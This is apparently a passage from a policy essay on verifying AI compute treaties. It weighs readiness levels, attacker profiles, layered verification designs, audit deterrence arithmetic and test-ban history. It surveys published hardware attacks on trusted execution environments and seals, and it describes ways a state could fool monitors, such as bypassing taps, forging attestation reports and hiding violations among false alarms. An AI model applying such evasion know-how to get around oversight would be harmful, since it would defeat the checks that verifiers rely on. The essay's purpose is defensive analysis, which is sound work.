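A funder could use the two axes to choose the next experiment. For the tap, that could be an early attack on a test bench. For the enclosure, solving the cooling problem first makes sense because the solution will determine where the openings are. Negotiators could set a minimum on both axes, such as TRL 7 and survival of a year-long attack by a team that has the design, spare copies and control of the building.

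### Attackers who do not fit in one line

The second axis assumes that attackers can be ranked. RAND makes this true by defining each class of attacker to have all the abilities of the classes below it. RAND acknowledges that real attackers differ in funding, skill, staff, access and infrastructure, and that a single scale simplifies these differences.

One attacker is clearly stronger than another only if it is at least as strong in every respect. An employee at a chip company may have no budget but know a secret that a foreign laboratory could not obtain for $100 million, while the laboratory has equipment that the employee could never use. Neither is clearly stronger, and each will defeat different devices.

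Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure containing a conductive mesh whose exact electrical properties generate a secret key. Cutting into the enclosure changes the mesh and destroys the key, and without the key the chip cannot decrypt the firmware it needs to run. This might stop a well-equipped laboratory. But a single employee of the manufacturer could leak the decrypted firmware, and a state would need to obtain it only once to unlock all its chips. A device with a fully public design and no secret shared between chips would leave the employee nothing to leak, but the laboratory could still open it and alter its circuits.

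RAND faced this problem at SL3, where it put insiders and criminal groups together because defending against them takes similar investment, even though the defences only partly overlap. Its benchmark includes the measures for both, which works for a list of precautions because a company can adopt all of them. But if a device is tested and stops the criminals but not the insider, a single level would leave out either the success or the failure.

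States also differ in which parts of the chip supply chain they control. A country that designs the best chips but has them made abroad can hide a function in the design, while a country that makes inferior chips entirely at home can change what leaves the factory. The three adversary tiers described earlier put both countries in the same class, although a given verification device might be safe from only one of them.

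The attacker's goal matters too. Petrie and Aarne note that one compromised device may be enough to steal sensitive data, while bypassing a licence restriction could require altered hardware in thousands or even millions of chips. If defeating each enclosure cost $100,000, stealing the data would cost that much, but freeing 20,000 chips for secret training would cost $2 billion. The same enclosure would therefore protect a secret poorly but still be a serious obstacle to a large training run. If the attacker found a software flaw that worked on every chip, the cost of freeing the chips could fall almost to that of stealing the data.

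That makes the price of an attack an unreliable basis for the grade. RAND adds that published prices overstate what a state pays per operation, because the state can develop a method once and use it many times. A flaw that costs $500,000 to find costs $50,000 per target if it works on ten targets. Testers could report the cost of developing an attack separately from the cost of repeating it, which would give a verifier much more information about large-scale secret training.

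These objections count against ranking attackers on a single scale, but they do not rule out a short profile. Negotiators know which states will sign, so they could agree on a few reference attackers instead of ranking every conceivable one. These might include a company that runs a data centre, a state that buys all its chips abroad, and a state whose own companies design and make them. For each, testers would record whether the attacker was trying to stay hidden and how many devices it had to defeat. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests a suitable pass mark for the whole system, which is that any evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

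A profile with three reference attackers and both covert and open behaviour has six entries per mechanism. That is manageable for a few devices, but someone still has to simulate attacks by the strongest state. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important American AI systems, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and manipulation of staff. Similar exercises could provide evidence for the highest grades, but a rival state would have little reason to believe the published result unless its own specialists had attacked the same device.

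### How long a grade should last

A new attack can defeat an unchanged device, so a grade for resistance to attack needs a date. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for audits. They observe that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails.

A design change, a published attack, or a new tool that made a known attack much cheaper could invalidate a network tap's grade. A fixed expiry date would account for gradual progress in attack methods that nobody announces.

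Suppose that each year there is a 15% chance that someone develops a new attack that defeats the device. A grade that was correct at the start then has a 0.85^*t* chance of still being correct after *t* years, which is 72% after two years and 20% after ten. Retesting such a device every two years would be reasonable if a wrong grade could do serious harm. Nobody knows the true rate for treaty hardware, and it probably differs between a simple tap and a processor with billions of transistors. Advances in AI that help people find flaws could suddenly raise the rate.

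The consequences of a new attack depend on whether the maker can repair the device. CNAS proposes a security module that would stop a chip from running without up-to-date firmware, so users would have to install repairs. A software flaw might then suspend a mechanism's grade for only a few weeks, but a flaw in the silicon could last as long as the chip, and replacing a generation of chips takes years. Forced updates also give attackers another target, because anyone who steals the keys that authorise updates could install their own firmware.

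An expiry date does not help if the grade was wrong from the start. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also gives examples of methods that states used for years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

A treaty would also need a rule for what happens when a grade lapses. Requiring the parties to stop relying on a device at once would let a state undermine verification by publishing an attack it had kept in reserve, but letting them carry on as before would make the grade's expiry date meaningless. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Negotiators could agree in advance that when a grade lapses, the parties will send more inspectors to the sites concerned until testers have cleared a repaired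 device.

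## Judging the whole verification system instead of each device

A profile of attackers still describes each device separately, but a state can cheat if it finds a single way around all of them. Three works on AI verification assign no readiness levels and instead examine whether a government could break an agreement undetected. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into tasks and list what engineers still have to solve. Harack and colleagues forecast which agreements states could verify, and when. Cankaya, also the first author of the paper on fingerprinting data-centre traffic, proposes a complete design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper that the research institute MIRI published in June 2026.

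### Four tasks and six layers

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, chip design and international relations. They consider only large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They split each of the verifier's two main tasks in two:

- Confirm that the prover really ran the work it declared.
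- Confirm that this work follows the rules, for instance by testing the declared model.
- Confirm that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Confirm that the prover has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A verifier that succeeds at all four tasks has ruled out a large violation. Success at three is worth much less, because a cheating state will choose the kind of violation that is least likely to be caught. If the verifier would detect 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the whole system detects about 30% of well-planned violations. A better network tap would not change that figure, whatever its TRL. The figure is approximate, since a state could also combine several violations that are each too small to notice.

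In this scheme, a layer is a set of similar tools that together cover all four tasks. For example, a tap cannot detect a data centre where nobody has installed one, so its layer also needs a way to track chips from factory to destruction, or servers that block forbidden work. For each technical layer, the table gives one of the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness | An unsolved problem |
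|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip mechanisms | The chip's own record of its work | The verifier may trust neither the chip's maker nor its owner | Checking that a finished chip matches its published design |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips | Showing from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus re-runs of declared work | The measurements are imprecise | Predicting how much power an honest job should use |
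| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report a violation | Accomplices may be few and loyal | None listed |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal a violation by accident | Accomplices may lie well | None listed |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | None listed |

Baker and colleagues left the three layers that rely on people off the list partly because their research was unclassified. Those layers may still have problems despite the gaps in the last column.

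These three layers need little new technology, so states could set them up quickly. Large AI projects also involve many potential informants. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini credits 1,254. But a government could give the forbidden work to a small, vetted group and keep it under surveillance. That group could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

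Informants can also protect the technical layers. An interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip's design normally needs several approvals, which means many employees would know about it. A state that added a hidden function would have to keep all of them quiet or bypass the usual procedure. An assessor who graded the chip by itself would miss this obstacle.

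### What has to happen before the technical layers work

Baker and colleagues found a plausible countermeasure to every way of cheating they identified. They conclude that states could eventually build six layers that each provide meaningful evidence. But they expect that states could probably get around all three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on the listed problems. These judgements rest on published research and interviews, because most of the equipment had not been built and so could not be attacked.

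Baker and colleagues report that most of these problems were also receiving little or no work in early 2025, because they arise only when chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all conspire against the verifier. The main exceptions were $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025.

Baker and colleagues recommend an order in which researchers would develop the tools and try them in pilot programmes, then some of the world's best attackers would try to break them, and only then would companies manufacture them in quantity. They choose this order because the organisations needed for the later steps have little time to spare. The attackers could come from intelligence agencies or an international competition. For on-chip mechanisms, at least, cost is another reason to attack first.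 Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so a flaw in the silicon is far cheaper to find before production.

Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years", even if the rules covered secret military uses. A crash programme for a few important data centres might take about a year, and a more robust system covering more chips would probably take one to three years of intense effort.

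The forecast depends on demanding conditions. Governments must want the system enough to pay for it and let inspectors in. Engineers must either rely on the confidential computing features of existing chips or build and install new devices that record network traffic. In both cases, the two sides must inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. They must also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where tests can run on the prover's secret data without revealing it to the verifier.

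That last condition is the most doubtful. Harack and colleagues write that it is not fully clear whether anyone can build such a data centre, or how long it would take. They also advise readers to assume a system has security flaws unless experts have scrutinised it intensely for years or decades. A system completed in three years could not have had that much scrutiny. Their forecast is therefore a more convincing estimate of when states could have a working system than of when they could rely on it against each other. They would answer that several imperfect mechanisms can protect one another, and that security can improve after installation.

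### A design in which each side trusts its own machines

Cankaya tries to avoid the two slowest steps, which are making new AI chips and persuading rivals to trust the same processor. The equipment should fit into existing data centres, take weeks or months to deploy, and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

Network taps would send hashes to the verifier, as in the fingerprinting design described earlier. The prover would take any challenged data to a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room would hold at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster would re-run the challenged work and check it against the rules, and a result would leave the room only if all the clusters agreed.

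The comparison protects both sides. If the verifier's cluster were rigged to leak part of the prover's model, its output would differ from the other clusters' output and be blocked. If the prover's cluster approved a forbidden job, the verifier's cluster would not, and the parties would investigate the mismatch. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but both have to inspect the simple optical parts that copy signals and make them flow in one direction.

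Even the chips a state buys for itself may be compromised, because chips fast enough to re-run AI work are too complex to check completely. Each side would therefore pair its fast machine with a small, simple device that holds the prover's claimed result. The fast machine would receive the inputs but not the claimed result, so a compromised machine could not copy the expected answer. The parties could also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat would have to fool future tests as well as present ones.

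The design still depends heavily on guards, cameras and sensors to monitor who touches the servers and whether the machines send out radio or sound signals that bypass the taps. It also doesn't cover hidden data centres. When a reader objected that rivals would also need a trusted way to track chips, Cankaya agreed and replied that the solutions were more political than technical. By the weakest-task rule, the treaty could still fail even if the design worked perfectly.

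Another reader doubted that anyone could re-run AI work exactly, because small differences in software can change the last digits of a calculation. Cankaya answered that common programs for running finished models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this but still thought training was much harder to repeat. Cankaya suggests verifying the use of finished models first, and auditing new models after training until better methods are ready.

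### Deterring a state that fears exposure

The design does not need to make cheating impossible, because it assumes a covert adversary, an idea from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, considers parties that distrust each other but want to compute something together from their private data. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that dishonest parties would follow the procedure while trying to learn secrets, or that they might do anything at all.

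A covert adversary may also do anything, but the procedure guarantees at least a fixed probability of catching it if it cheats. Nargis and Hasan call this probability the deterrence factor in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*. The guarantee is weaker than complete protection, but it allows much more efficient procedures.

As Cankaya expresses the model, a covert adversary will not cheat when *d* × *C* is greater than *G*, where *d* is the chance of detection, *C* the loss from being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. If a state would lose twice what it hopes to gain, the chance of detection has to be above 50% to deter it. If it would lose ten times as much, the chance only has to be above 10%.

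Random audits can reach such figures by examining only a small share of workloads. As with random hash challenges, auditors who examine a random 1% of all workloads catch at least one of *k* illicit ones with probability 1 − 0.99^*k*.

| Illicit workloads | Chance that a 1% audit includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

A state that would lose twice as much from being caught as it gained from cheating should avoid any plan that needs more than about 69 illicit workloads. The audit does little to stop a state that needs only ten. It therefore suits a treaty on large training runs better than a ban on a use of AI that could do harm even at a small scale.

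The audits also need a smaller share of resources as data centres grow. Cankaya considers replacing the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. One AI chip takes about 800 seconds to prove one use of a fairly small language model, so 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If the verifier chose which requests to check at random and every proof succeeded, it could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the work broke the rules. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle 17 billion requests a day, so nearly five million of them could still break the rules. Whether that is too many depends on what people could do with them.

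Limiting the gain from cheating may be harder than raising the chance of detection. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the history of arms control to AI and warns that a large enough lead might give one state a lasting, decisive advantage. If the gain exceeds any penalty its rivals could impose, even certain detection will not deter that state. Detection also comes too late to prevent the gain if the state has already finished training a forbidden model and copied it.

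### When one flaw blinds the auditors

The audit figures hold only if auditors recognise every illicit workload they examine, but occasional mistakes do limited damage. If auditors recognise only half of the illicit workloads in their sample, the chance of catching a state that runs 300 falls from 95% to 78%, and doubling the number of audits brings it back to 95%.

More audits do not help against a flaw that the prover can exploit every time. If the prover has a hidden cable around the tap, its illicit traffic produces no hashes for the auditors to choose. If it can make the tap record false data, every audit will look normal. In either case, the chance of detection is zero, whether the state runs 300 illicit workloads or 300,000.

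Experts could allow for such a flaw by lowering their estimate, as in the earlier calculation for staged cheating, but the result could be misleading because the prover knows more than they do about whether the flaw exists. If experts think a flaw is 20% likely, their estimated chance of detecting 300 illicit workloads falls from 95% to 76%, which still looks high enough to deter many violations. However, the prover cheats only when there is a flaw and it faces almost no risk of detection, and stays honest when the chance is 95%.

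The prover may also have some doubt. If a state has rehearsed an attack on copies and is 90% sure that it will work on the real system, there is still a 10% chance that the attack will fail, and a 95% chance that a failed attack will be detected. The combined risk of detection is 9.5%, which is enough to deter the state only if the harm from exposure would exceed about ten and a half times the gain.

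Having to get past every defence every time is a serious obstacle when each attempt carries a new risk of failure, as bribing a guard does. If each attempt has a 1% risk of exposure, 300 attempts carry a 95% risk of being exposed at least once. But a software flaw often works every time or not at all, so once a state has used one successfully, using it another 299 times may add very little risk.

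Several layers of verification can reduce the danger if they fail independently. Harack and colleagues give the example of a state that has a 20% chance of defeating one mechanism and a 5% chance of defeating another. If the two are independent, its chance of defeating both is 1%. By the same calculation, six layers that each miss half of all violations would together miss about 1.6%.

If there is also a 10% chance that one event defeats all six layers, the combined system misses 10% + 0.9 × 1.6%, or about 11%, of violations. Even a hundred more layers would not bring this below 10% if the same event defeated them too. The independence of the layers may therefore matter more than their number.

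Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but some share obvious weaknesses. The tap and sensor layers would probably send their data to specially secured clusters for analysis, so a state that corrupted those clusters could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if everyone who knows about the violation is loyal and lies well. Harack and colleagues' two technical approaches rely on different hardware to record the prover's work, but both need the neutral data centre to check the records.

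Cankaya's three clusters could share a flaw as well, for instance if they all used the same piece of software. The design therefore uses parts from separate suppliers and as little common code as possible. This adds work, because engineers must build and test three different systems that still give identical answers.

Ratings for individual devices would not reveal these connections. Two mechanisms that have each survived a year of attacks could depend on the same camera supplier. A red team would have to attack the assembled system, with permission to look for a single action that disables several layers.

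### False alarms and deniable cheating

Detection deters a state only if other governments believe the result, and they are harder to convince when a check requires judgement. A computer can determine with near certainty whether a model is on an approved list, but judging whether someone is using it for a forbidden purpose is much less exact. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could make such judgements, but acknowledges that their accuracy and resistance to manipulation are open questions.

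If a data centre ran a million workloads a month and 300 were illicit, a 1% audit would examine 10,000 workloads, including about three illicit ones. An AI inspector that wrongly flagged 1% of permitted workloads would also raise about 100 false alarms. The audit would very probably catch a violation, but only about three of its 103 alarms would be real. A second check with an independent 1% error rate would reduce the false alarms to about one. It would help much less if both checks wrongly flagged the same unusual but innocent workloads.

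A reader of Cankaya's draft pointed out that, instead of avoiding the audits, a prover could exploit this by keeping its violations within the normal number of anomalies until the verifier learned to ignore them. The reader added that no political procedure could fix the problem afterwards, because the false-alarm rate limits how much anyone can conclude from an alarm. Cankaya recognises the danger but leaves the investigation procedure for later work. Until someone designs one, the 95% in the audit calculation is the chance of finding evidence of cheating, and the chance of proving it is lower.

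Cryptographers have faced a similar problem. According to *Calling Out Cheaters: Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, an honest party in the basic covert model can detect cheating but cannot convince an outsider, such as a judge. The paper proposes a procedure that also produces a certificate of the cheating. The honest party can publish this certificate without revealing its own data, and a dishonest party cannot forge one.

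Treaty hardware could partly provide something similar. If a tap signs a hash and the prover cannot produce matching data, a third party can confirm the mismatch. But the certificate would not show why the data and hash failed to match, so the prover could still blame a faulty tap.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier could ask for an explanation, then investigate one site or group of employees more closely, then request more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, it could demand that the prover switch off some of its chips during the investigation. States could also impose a small penalty for each unresolved case, so that repeated doubtful incidents would have consequences.

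The parties would have to agree on these steps in advance, because the verifier can abuse false alarms too. It could rig one of its machines to give a wrong answer in the sealed room and use the resulting failure to signal one bit of secret information. Cankaya therefore wants a limit on such faults, and the prover could demand its own investigation if they exceeded it.

### Three inspections or seven

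Even with an accurate estimate of the detection rate, governments would have to decide whether the rate was high enough. They faced this decision in the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would be spies.

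Both sides repeatedly changed the number of inspections they proposed. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three, then withdrew its offer in November 1961. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev accepted inspections again in a letter to Kennedy in December 1962, but his government would allow two or three at most. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven.

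Better seismology might explain part of the American reduction, but it can hardly explain why the Soviet offer went from three inspections to none and back to three in little more than two years. Kennedy's officials also disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Daley concludes that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

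In a hypothetical year with 100 suspicious tremors, five of them secret tests, three inspections at randomly chosen sites would have a 14% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 31% chance. Seven is better, but a government would still have to judge whether 31% is enough, or whether the improvement is worth four more visits by possible spies.

The two sides never settled the number. Daley notes that they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. In 1963 they agreed to ban all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to verify. This exception removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The National Security Archive adds that underground testing then became routine.

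Technical evidence did limit the argument. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and scientists could estimate how hard that would be. But opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects the same dispute over AI, where critics could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

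A readiness scale would not settle such a dispute, because opponents could insist that every device reach the highest level first, and supporters could reply that a lower level is enough for this treaty. Harack and colleagues describe a similar choice, in which a perfect system covers 80% of a state's computing hardware. Whether the other 20% mattered would depend on why the parties had made the agreement.

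In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as the number of checks and how much access inspectors had. START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at about 59. The Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19, although biological weapons are also extremely dangerous. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain cases like this better than the danger of the weapons does, but they do not test this interpretation.

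Their scores also depend on weights they chose, and the ranking shifts when readers change those weights in an interactive tool. Such scores can help people compare treaties, but they cannot determine how much verification negotiators should demand.

Governments can still decide in advance how much doubt they will accept for a particular treaty. They could require, for example, a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden training run of a given size within 30 days. Daley recommends that the parties also agree beforehand on which attackers to simulate, disclose who pays for the tests, and have independent teams repeat them. This would make it harder for opponents to raise the standard whenever an agreement was close.

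A general scale could not use the same figure for all treaties, because what a state gains by cheating and loses by being caught will differ each time. A very strict standard could also backfire. The verifier would need more access to meet it, which would increase the prover's fear of spying and could lead it to allow less of it.

### Comparing projects without levels

Funders could reasonably object that judging the whole system doesn't help them choose between individual tools. Baker and colleagues list eleven challenges for the three technical layers, but do not rank them or estimate what each would cost. Their summary table describes each layer's advantages and disadvantages in words. A funder with $5 million could not tell from it whether to support a tool for checking chip designs or one for analysing network traffic. TRLs would at least show which tool was closer to working and give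 the funder milestones for releasing the money.

The funder can also compare projects using the weakest-task rule. If the verifier would detect 80% of false declarations and 30% of hidden data centres, a project that raises the second figure to 45% improves the whole system by 15 percentage points, while one that raises the first to 95% doesn't improve it at all, even if its technology is more advanced. The funder might then do better to pay for chip registries and inspectors than for a new device.

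Judging the whole system is difficult because nobody has reliable figures for any of the four tasks. Experts would have to guess, and a wrong guess about which task is weakest could send all the money to the wrong project. A TRL is less relevant to a treaty, but the funder can check it against a test record.

The value of a project also depends on what other people build. A network tap and a method for analysing its records are of little use without each other. A funder who judged the two grant applications separately could reasonably reject both, even though funding them together might be the best use of the money.

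Baker and colleagues' order of work could serve as a simple scale, with stages for development and pilots, attack by leading experts, and manufacture. It is much coarser than the nine readiness levels, but no project could reach manufacture before experts had tried to break it. A funder could ask each applicant which of the four tasks the project serves, what else has to exist before it is useful, and who will attack it before anyone manufactures it. The answers would not combine into one number, and two funders could reasonably rank the same applications differently.

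## How mature security hardware has fared under attack

Requiring attack tests before negotiators rely on a device makes sense only if devices that pass keep resisting attacks for a useful time. AI verification hardware is too new for anyone to know whether it will. TEEs, tamper-indicating seals and nuclear safeguards equipment have longer histories, but these provide only partial evidence.

### Repeated reviews of Intel's TDX

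The history of Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is the closest thing to a repeated test. TDX is a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. Before releasing it, Intel paid outside hackers to look for flaws in a simulated version, in two rounds over several months. Security experts at Google then reviewed the code of version 1.0, and Google Project Zero (2023) reported ten confirmed vulnerabilities. According to Intel, the review took nine months and also led to five smaller improvements.

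Version 1.5 had a similar history. Intel says Microsoft's researchers reviewed it for four months before its release. In 2025 Google spent five months examining the released version and found five more vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. The trade magazine CRN reports that one of the five gave a malicious cloud operator access to everything in a protected machine, even after the machine had passed the customer's check that it was protected. Intel repaired all five. In August 2026, Intel announced further flaws in TDX, rated the advisory high in severity and released more repairs (Intel, 2026).

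Capable teams twice found vulnerabilities in TDX after other capable people had searched it, which is a good reason not to rely on a single review. These findings are weaker evidence of how long a successful review stays valid, because Intel kept changing the code. Google concentrated on two features added in version 1.5, one for moving a running virtual machine to another server and one for dividing it into parts. Microsoft's team may have spent more of its time elsewhere. The drop from ten vulnerabilities to five between Google's two reviews is not a trend, since the reviews differed in length and scope. Intel repaired what the reviewers found, so TDX is probably harder to attack than it would have been without the reviews.

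### Attacks on TEEs already in use

Intel began selling an older TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), in 2015. The first published attacks exploited mistakes in the programs that customers ran inside it. From 2018, researchers broke SGX itself several times, and Intel repeatedly issued fixes. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a survey of these attacks, examined six major flaws and found that computer makers took almost two months to pass the fixes on. Some products received fixes only after several months, and some never received one.

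The survey describes how one flaw affected the Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions private. Every participating computer held the same master key inside Intel SGX. Researchers told Intel about the flaw in December 2021 and made it public on August 9, 2022. The network kept admitting vulnerable computers until October 4, eight weeks later. During that time, the survey's researchers bought a vulnerable computer, joined the network and extracted the master key.

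Intel runs the service used to check whether an SGX machine is trustworthy. It planned to start rejecting unrepaired machines in March 2023, seven months after the flaw became public, but later moved the date up to November 2022. Intel delayed to give manufacturers time to distribute the repair, which is sensible for a commercial product. A treaty verifier relying on this service would have accepted reports from machines with a publicly known flaw for almost four months.

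Nobody knows whether anyone else took the key. The network's developers estimated that 4% of the computers registered before October 4 might have been vulnerable, but the estimate leaves out attackers who hid their preparations. Someone who prepared in time could finish the attack years later and read old transactions. Suspending a device's grade after an attack becomes public would therefore not recover secrets that had already leaked.

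AMD's TEE, SEV-SNP, has had similar trouble. In 2023, researchers published a software attack that broke its protection against altered data. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a more fundamental failure in AMD's Milan server processors, which went on sale in 2021. Software alone was enough to extract the root secret from which a processor derives the keys that sign its reports. A verifier normally relies on those signatures to tell a secure, updated machine from an insecure one.

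The surrounding software can also fail while the chip works as intended. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that connects users to a TEE. A user could check a genuine machine and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected products include Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. Under a treaty, a verifier could similarly receive a truthful report about a machine other than the one doing the work.

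This list of breaks cannot give a failure rate, because the number of failed attacks is unknown. A researcher who attacks a chip for a year without success usually has little to publish, so a product that nobody has attacked looks as secure as one that resisted many attempts. Twenty published breaks could come from 25 attempts or from 2,000, and a device that has passed a test would deserve much more trust in the second case. The list also omits successful attacks that intelligence agencies keep secret because they intend to use them.

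### Physical attacks for less than $1,000

Three attacks published in 2025 and 2026 require someone to fit a small device inside the server. The attacker must also control the server's software, as the owner of a data centre normally does.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Products affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | Intel and AMD servers with the older DDR4 memory | Extracted protected secrets |
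| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with the current DDR5 memory | Extracted secret keys and forged reports that a machine was trustworthy |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Altered protected data and, on Intel's TDX, read it and forged reports |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they attacked server TEEs with equipment built from second-hand parts and simple tools. It cost less than 1% of the price given in earlier work for comparable equipment, which was about $170,000. An assessor using the older figure would have placed the attack beyond the reach of most hobbyists and so overestimated the products' security. According to the paper, the attack affects nearly all server TEEs that were on sale at the time.

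In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say in *DDRop* that someone can install their device in minutes during a single visit, after which the rest of the attack needs only software. The $159 figure excludes their research and the labour of assembly, which must have cost far more. But they have published the designs, so the next attacker can skip most of that work.

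TEE.fail also affected AI accelerators. Chuang and colleagues ran AI workloads with no TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's check that the work was protected. They could even use a report from an NVIDIA chip in a different computer as if it came from their own. They did this by breaking the security of the Intel processor that works alongside the AI chip, without having to break the AI chip. A verifier that depended on such reports could approve a declared workload that had never run under the agreed conditions.

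Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its position on earlier attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about another physical attack. After Battering RAM, Intel also urged customers to guard their machines and pointed to an additional encryption feature in some of its processors, according to SecurityWeek. No software or firmware update can remove the weakness that Battering RAM exploits. *TEE Anchor* reaches a similar conclusion about both 2025 attacks and says that a fix requires changing the processor's encryption hardware.

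The 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD products provide limited evidence about how long a passed security test remains valid. The companies had never claimed that the products would withstand an attacker who could physically modify the hardware, so the attacks did not invalidate any earlier pass. They show what happened when skilled people tested a threat that the original assessments had left out.

The move to newer memory offers a more direct clue about durability. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the design of DDR5 blocked the technique behind Battering RAM. DDRop got around that obstacle about a year later, and several of the same researchers worked on both attacks. DDRop was also the first attack to alter protected data on a fully updated TDX system. TDX has an optional stronger mode that would have stopped some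 of DDRop's effects, but not the forged reports. This is only one case, and the engineers who designed DDR5 did not intend the obstacle as a defence against these researchers.

De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways an attacker could get access to a server, including corrupt technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion by a government. Under a treaty, the prover would need none of these, because it would already own the building that houses the server. Yet some new proposals for AI verification keep the commercial assumption that physical attacks are out of scope. One is *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving properties of large AI models, which relies on TDX and NVIDIA's H100 chip. It could be useful between a company and its customers, but a verifier that used it against a state would need another way to protect the machines from physical attack.

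For about a year, NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory as the defence against attacks that corrupt data in its graphics chips' memory. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that researchers then overcame that defence on workstation chips. This case is closer to a proven defence that later failed, since NVIDIA had told customers to rely on it.

In the other case, Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, reported unlocking the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card that NVIDIA had sold with much of its computing power and memory disabled. The unlocked card performs 200 trillion operations a second and can use 64 gigabytes of memory. The case matters because several on-chip mechanisms would also restrict what a working chip can do. NVIDIA released the card in 2021, so its restrictions apparently held for about five years. But nobody knows how many people tried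 to remove them, and NVIDIA designed them to separate two markets, which takes less protection than stopping a state.

### Seals and the inspectors who check them

A guard could stop someone who needs only three minutes inside a server, or a camera could record them. A seal on the server's case is cheaper, and many treaty proposals include one. An attacker defeats a seal by opening and closing it without leaving a trace the inspector notices.

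In 1997, Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory published the best-known study of seals. Their team examined 94 designs from companies and the US government. Most were in wide use, some for critical purposes, and many would presumably have rated TRL 9 under the standard readiness definitions. The team defeated all 94 with quick, cheap and simple methods.

Unlike the list of attacks on TEEs, this study has a known number of attempts. If the 94 seals had been a random sample, the result would show with 95% confidence that the team could defeat at least 97% of all such seals. But they were not, and many were ordinary commercial products that no treaty would use for its most important equipment. Manufacturers have also had almost three decades to improve their designs. Because no seal passed, the study cannot show how long a passing result would stay valid.

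Petrie and Aarne, among others, regard tamper-evident enclosures as easier to build than tamper-proof ones, and Ansari accepts tamper evidence as the right standard against states. Both views may be right about the engineering, but a seal that is easy to build may also be easy to defeat. The Los Alamos team found weaknesses in seals that years of ordinary use had not revealed. Designers who choose a seal over a tamper-proof enclosure would still need testers to attack both the seal and the procedure that inspectors use to examine it.

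### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

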